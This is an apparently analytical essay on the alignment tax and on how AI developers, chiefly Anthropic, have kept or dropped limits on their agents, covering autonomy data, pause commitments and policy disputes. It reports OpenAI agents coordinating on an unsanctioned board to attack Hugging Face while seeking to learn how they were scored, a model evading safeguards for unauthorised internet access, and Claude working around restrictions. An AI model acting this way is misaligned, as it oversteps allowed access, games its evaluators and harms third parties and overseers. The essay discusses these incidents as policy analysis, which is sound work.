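In *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (2026), Robin Young of the University of Cambridge tries to explain why some safety measures reduce performance and others don't. A neural network represents whatever it is processing as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. In Young's model, safety training moves the point by at most B.

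Let ΔS be how far the point moves in the safety direction, ΔC how far it moves in the direction of some capability, and α the angle between the two directions. For any given change in capability, the largest possible safety gain is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

Young defines a tax rate τ, which for a single capability equals cos² α, where α is the angle between the safety and capability directions. If the directions are at right angles, τ is 0 and the developer can get the full safety gain B without losing any capability.

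Suppose the angle is 60°. A developer who keeps capability unchanged (ΔC = 0) gets a safety gain of B sin 60°, or about 0.87B. To get the full safety gain of B, the developer has to move straight in the safety direction, which also raises capability by B cos 60°, or 0.5B. If the angle is 120°, the tax rate and the safety gain at unchanged capability are the same, but getting the full gain lowers capability by 0.5B.

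| Angle α | Tax rate τ | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change at full safety gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +B |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87B | +0.5B |
| 90° | 0 | B | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87B | −0.5B |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −B |

We can't tell from τ alone whether a safety gain comes with a loss of capability (a tax) or an increase (a subsidy). Young writes that when τ is 1, any safety gain requires a loss of capability. That is true when α is 180°, but when α is 0° the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. Young does allow for a "negative tax" elsewhere in the paper. To know which case applies, a developer needs the sign of cos α as well as its square.

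The model also suggests which taxes will shrink as AI grows. Some overlap between safety and capability is accidental, because a network has to fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions. Under Young's assumptions, this part of the tax rate is roughly the number of unrelated capabilities divided by the number of dimensions. With 40 such capabilities and 4,000 dimensions, it would be about 1 percent, and doubling the dimensions would halve it. But some overlap comes from the tasks themselves. Persuasive writing and manipulation both require understanding what the reader believes, so a bigger network wouldn't separate them. Karnofsky's AI without psychology would therefore lose a lot of performance on any job that involves explaining things to people.

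Young's equations depend on strong assumptions. Safety and capability have to behave like straight-line directions, at least for small changes to the original model. The results describe the model's average behaviour, not its behaviour under attack, and they hold only if the developer has found the right safety direction. Young cites several earlier experiments that fit the equations but doesn't count them as evidence, since other theoretical models would fit them too.

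The model also leaves out limits on autonomy. Waiting for a person's approval doesn't change anything inside the network, so ΔC is 0 no matter how much the wait slows the work.

Removing knowledge therefore seems to reduce performance little when the AI's job doesn't require that knowledge. Imitation and MONA probably reduce it little where people already know what good work looks like, and a lot where the best methods are ones nobody would have thought of or approved. AlphaGo's victory doesn't show how much performance is lost by limiting an AI to narrow skills, because its opponent wasn't a general AI with the same resources. For the bridging plan, the most useful missing test would give a myopic AI and an ordinary one the same months-long safety research project, and have experts judge the results without knowing which AI produced them.

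## Have users and developers kept the limits?

Many users, at least in programming, have loosened the limits on AI agents as they gained experience. Developers have a mixed record. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew what many people had understood as a promise to pause if its AI became too dangerous. It kept the safeguards it already had, and in November it chose to delay its next model.

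### How much freedom users give agents

The best data come from Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs software. Users can approve its actions one at a time or have them all approved automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. Roughly 20 percent of new users' sessions ran on full automatic approval, and the share rose with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. This is still oversight, but an action can take effect before anyone looks at it, so there is no longer a human in the loop.

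The longest runs grew too. Anthropic found that the run length exceeded by only one run in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was steady and didn't jump with each new model, which suggests that users were giving the agent more freedom, not just getting a better agent. Later in the study the figure fell to about 42 minutes, perhaps partly because people returning from holiday swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work. The median run was much shorter, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary jobs.

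Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Better models could explain both changes, though, so the figures don't show that intervening less improved the results.

Agents have also taken on more of the work. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its own codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for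 frontier AI*, though people may still have reviewed that code. Programming may also be unusually easy to hand over, because programmers can test code and undo most mistakes.

Elsewhere, reliability often matters more than speed. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) drew on a survey of 306 practitioners and interviews with 20 teams that had deployed agents. It found that developers made agents reliable through the design of the whole system rather than through better algorithms. One way to do that is to give the agent fewer decisions to make.

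Suppose an insurer's AI agent handles 1,000 claims a day and gets 2 percent wrong, and each error costs $500. The errors cost $10,000 a day. If human review costs $3 a claim and catches 80 percent of the errors, the insurer pays $3,000 for review and $2,000 for the remaining errors, saving $5,000 a day. But if a better agent gets only 0.5 percent wrong, the errors cost $2,500 without review and $3,500 with it, including the cost of review, so the insurer would save money by dropping the reviewers. A firm that limits its AI only to avoid everyday errors will probably lift the limit as the AI improves, whether or not the AI has become safer in Karnofsky's sense.

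### What autonomy has cost developers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, which fits the evidence that training can teach models to seek their grader's approval.

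California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If courts make developers pay for such damage, limits will look cheaper to them.

In another incident at OpenAI in September, an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. The company responded by delaying the training of its most powerful models, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

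Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This restored a limit the company had lifted, and presumably made its tests less realistic.

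### Is AI used for safety research limited?

Under Karnofsky's bridging plan, limited AI would do the research needed to make stronger AI safe. Developers now use AI for safety work, sometimes with clear results. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty programme. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic judged the comparison itself and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

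An AI given a narrow job like this one can still have broad skills. Anthropic has also had Claude do safety work that a limited AI of Karnofsky's kind would find difficult. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Reviewing that assessment requires reading how Anthropic trains, tests and monitors Claude, which is the knowledge Karnofsky suggested withholding. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

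Anthropic restricts what its AI can do inside the company by running models in isolated environments, monitoring their use and blocking some actions. These measures limit the AI's freedom to act, but apparently not its knowledge, its skills or how far ahead it can plan.

Karnofsky's worry that the same AI would also speed up the development of stronger AI has come true. METR studied this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

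The bridging plan also requires developers to put safety research first. Anthropic took a small step towards this in November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future ones (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Staff can still use the model for safety research during that time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed an industry-wide wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

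### The promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) for managing catastrophic risks in September 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still publicly promised to train or release a potentially catastrophic model only with safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy required specific safeguards at each level of capability. If a model was going to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

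A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contained an escape clause, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. At first the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

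Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. Some safeguards that Anthropic had presented as its own commitments became recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place, including the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also added Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding public goals.

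By July, Anthropic's policy was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which commits the company to delay development in only two situations. Both involve AI that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them.

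Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to drop limits is strongest. Anthropic is still free to pause in such a race, as the policy has stated explicitly since April, but it doesn't have to.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky has close ties to Anthropic and was defending a change he had pushed for himself. He led the work on version 3.0. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

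One of Karnofsky's reasons was that he thought Anthropic could have the safeguards for the next levels ready in time only by pausing, possibly for years, or by slowing down about as much. Those safeguards would have included protecting models from government-backed thieves. In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) cited a report from the research institute RAND that described the highest standard of security as "currently not possible".

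He also thought the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. If staff concluded that a model had reached the next level, the company might have to pause, so they were under pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He didn't think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure.

Unclear evidence made a pause harder to justify. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its AI helping someone make a biological weapon was low. Nine months later, despite supporting a large laboratory trial, it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Karnofsky expected a company that paused on such unclear evidence to look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

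Finally, he denied that AI companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by not holding back. He thought that some companies close behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity. But that would also be true in a prisoner's dilemma, so it can't settle the matter. Suppose a rival values racing alone at 3, a joint pause at 2, a joint race at 1 and pausing alone at 0. It would race if it could, but it would accept an enforceable agreement to pause, because it prefers a joint pause to a joint race. If it instead valued a joint race at 2 and a joint pause at 1, it would refuse. In both cases, the best outcome for the rival is that Anthropic pauses alone.

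Karnofsky's conclusion depends on whether some rivals would rather everyone raced than everyone paused. He may be right that they would, but he named no companies. Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem", which suggests that an agreement could help. If Karnofsky is right, somebody would have to impose the rules on companies that don't want them.

### Was it a broken promise?

Some critics thought Anthropic had made its commitment look more binding than it was. Others thought the commitment had been stronger than Anthropic now suggested, so dropping it broke a promise. The escape clause supports the first complaint better than the second. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the commitment was binding, though they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

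Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change but became more positive. They considered it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it wouldn't follow, and they valued the new reports, which also cover some models that the company uses only internally. But they thought that the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely grades its own progress. Williams and Freund suggested that it could have made more commitments that didn't depend on its rivals' actions, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

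It was honest of the company to withdraw a promise it wouldn't have kept. But the withdrawal is also a reason to expect little from similar promises by other developers, because a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of current ones. A few days earlier, METR had agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

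The threshold is based on one in the old policy that, in Karnofsky's view, would have required a pause or slowdown. Anthropic has since revised the definition, so the comparison isn't exact. But less than nine months after dropping the promise, the company had probably reached a point where the old policy would have required it to slow down or use the escape clause. The new policy requires it to work on security, keep detailed records of its AI development, test its models' alignment and submit to outside review.

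### The November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to better protect them from theft and improve their alignment. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improved, and it was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. According to Constantin, no incident had caused the delay.

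Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it. Yet Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading can't show what they thought of it on its own.

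The delay is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's earlier position. In June it supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but he argues that the field must slow down and asks for legislation to make other companies do so too. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent AI should become. This is some evidence that at least one rival would accept a joint slowdown, though proposing limits is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying.

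We can't tell from this whether developers would remove a limit built into a model. A company's board can change a policy of pausing, but a filter on the training data limits the finished model whatever the company later decides, though the developer could leave the filter out of its next model. Anthropic's classifiers fall in between. They are separate from the model and the company could switch them off, but it kept them when it dropped its promise to pause, and in 2026 it postponed some launches to improve them.

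### The dispute with the Pentagon

Limits on how customers use an AI can also hurt its developer's business. Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a California court had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

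Anthropic kept some of its security work. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cited reports that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. But the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Some customers may be less willing to use a developer's AI if the developer keeps enough control over it to enforce limits.
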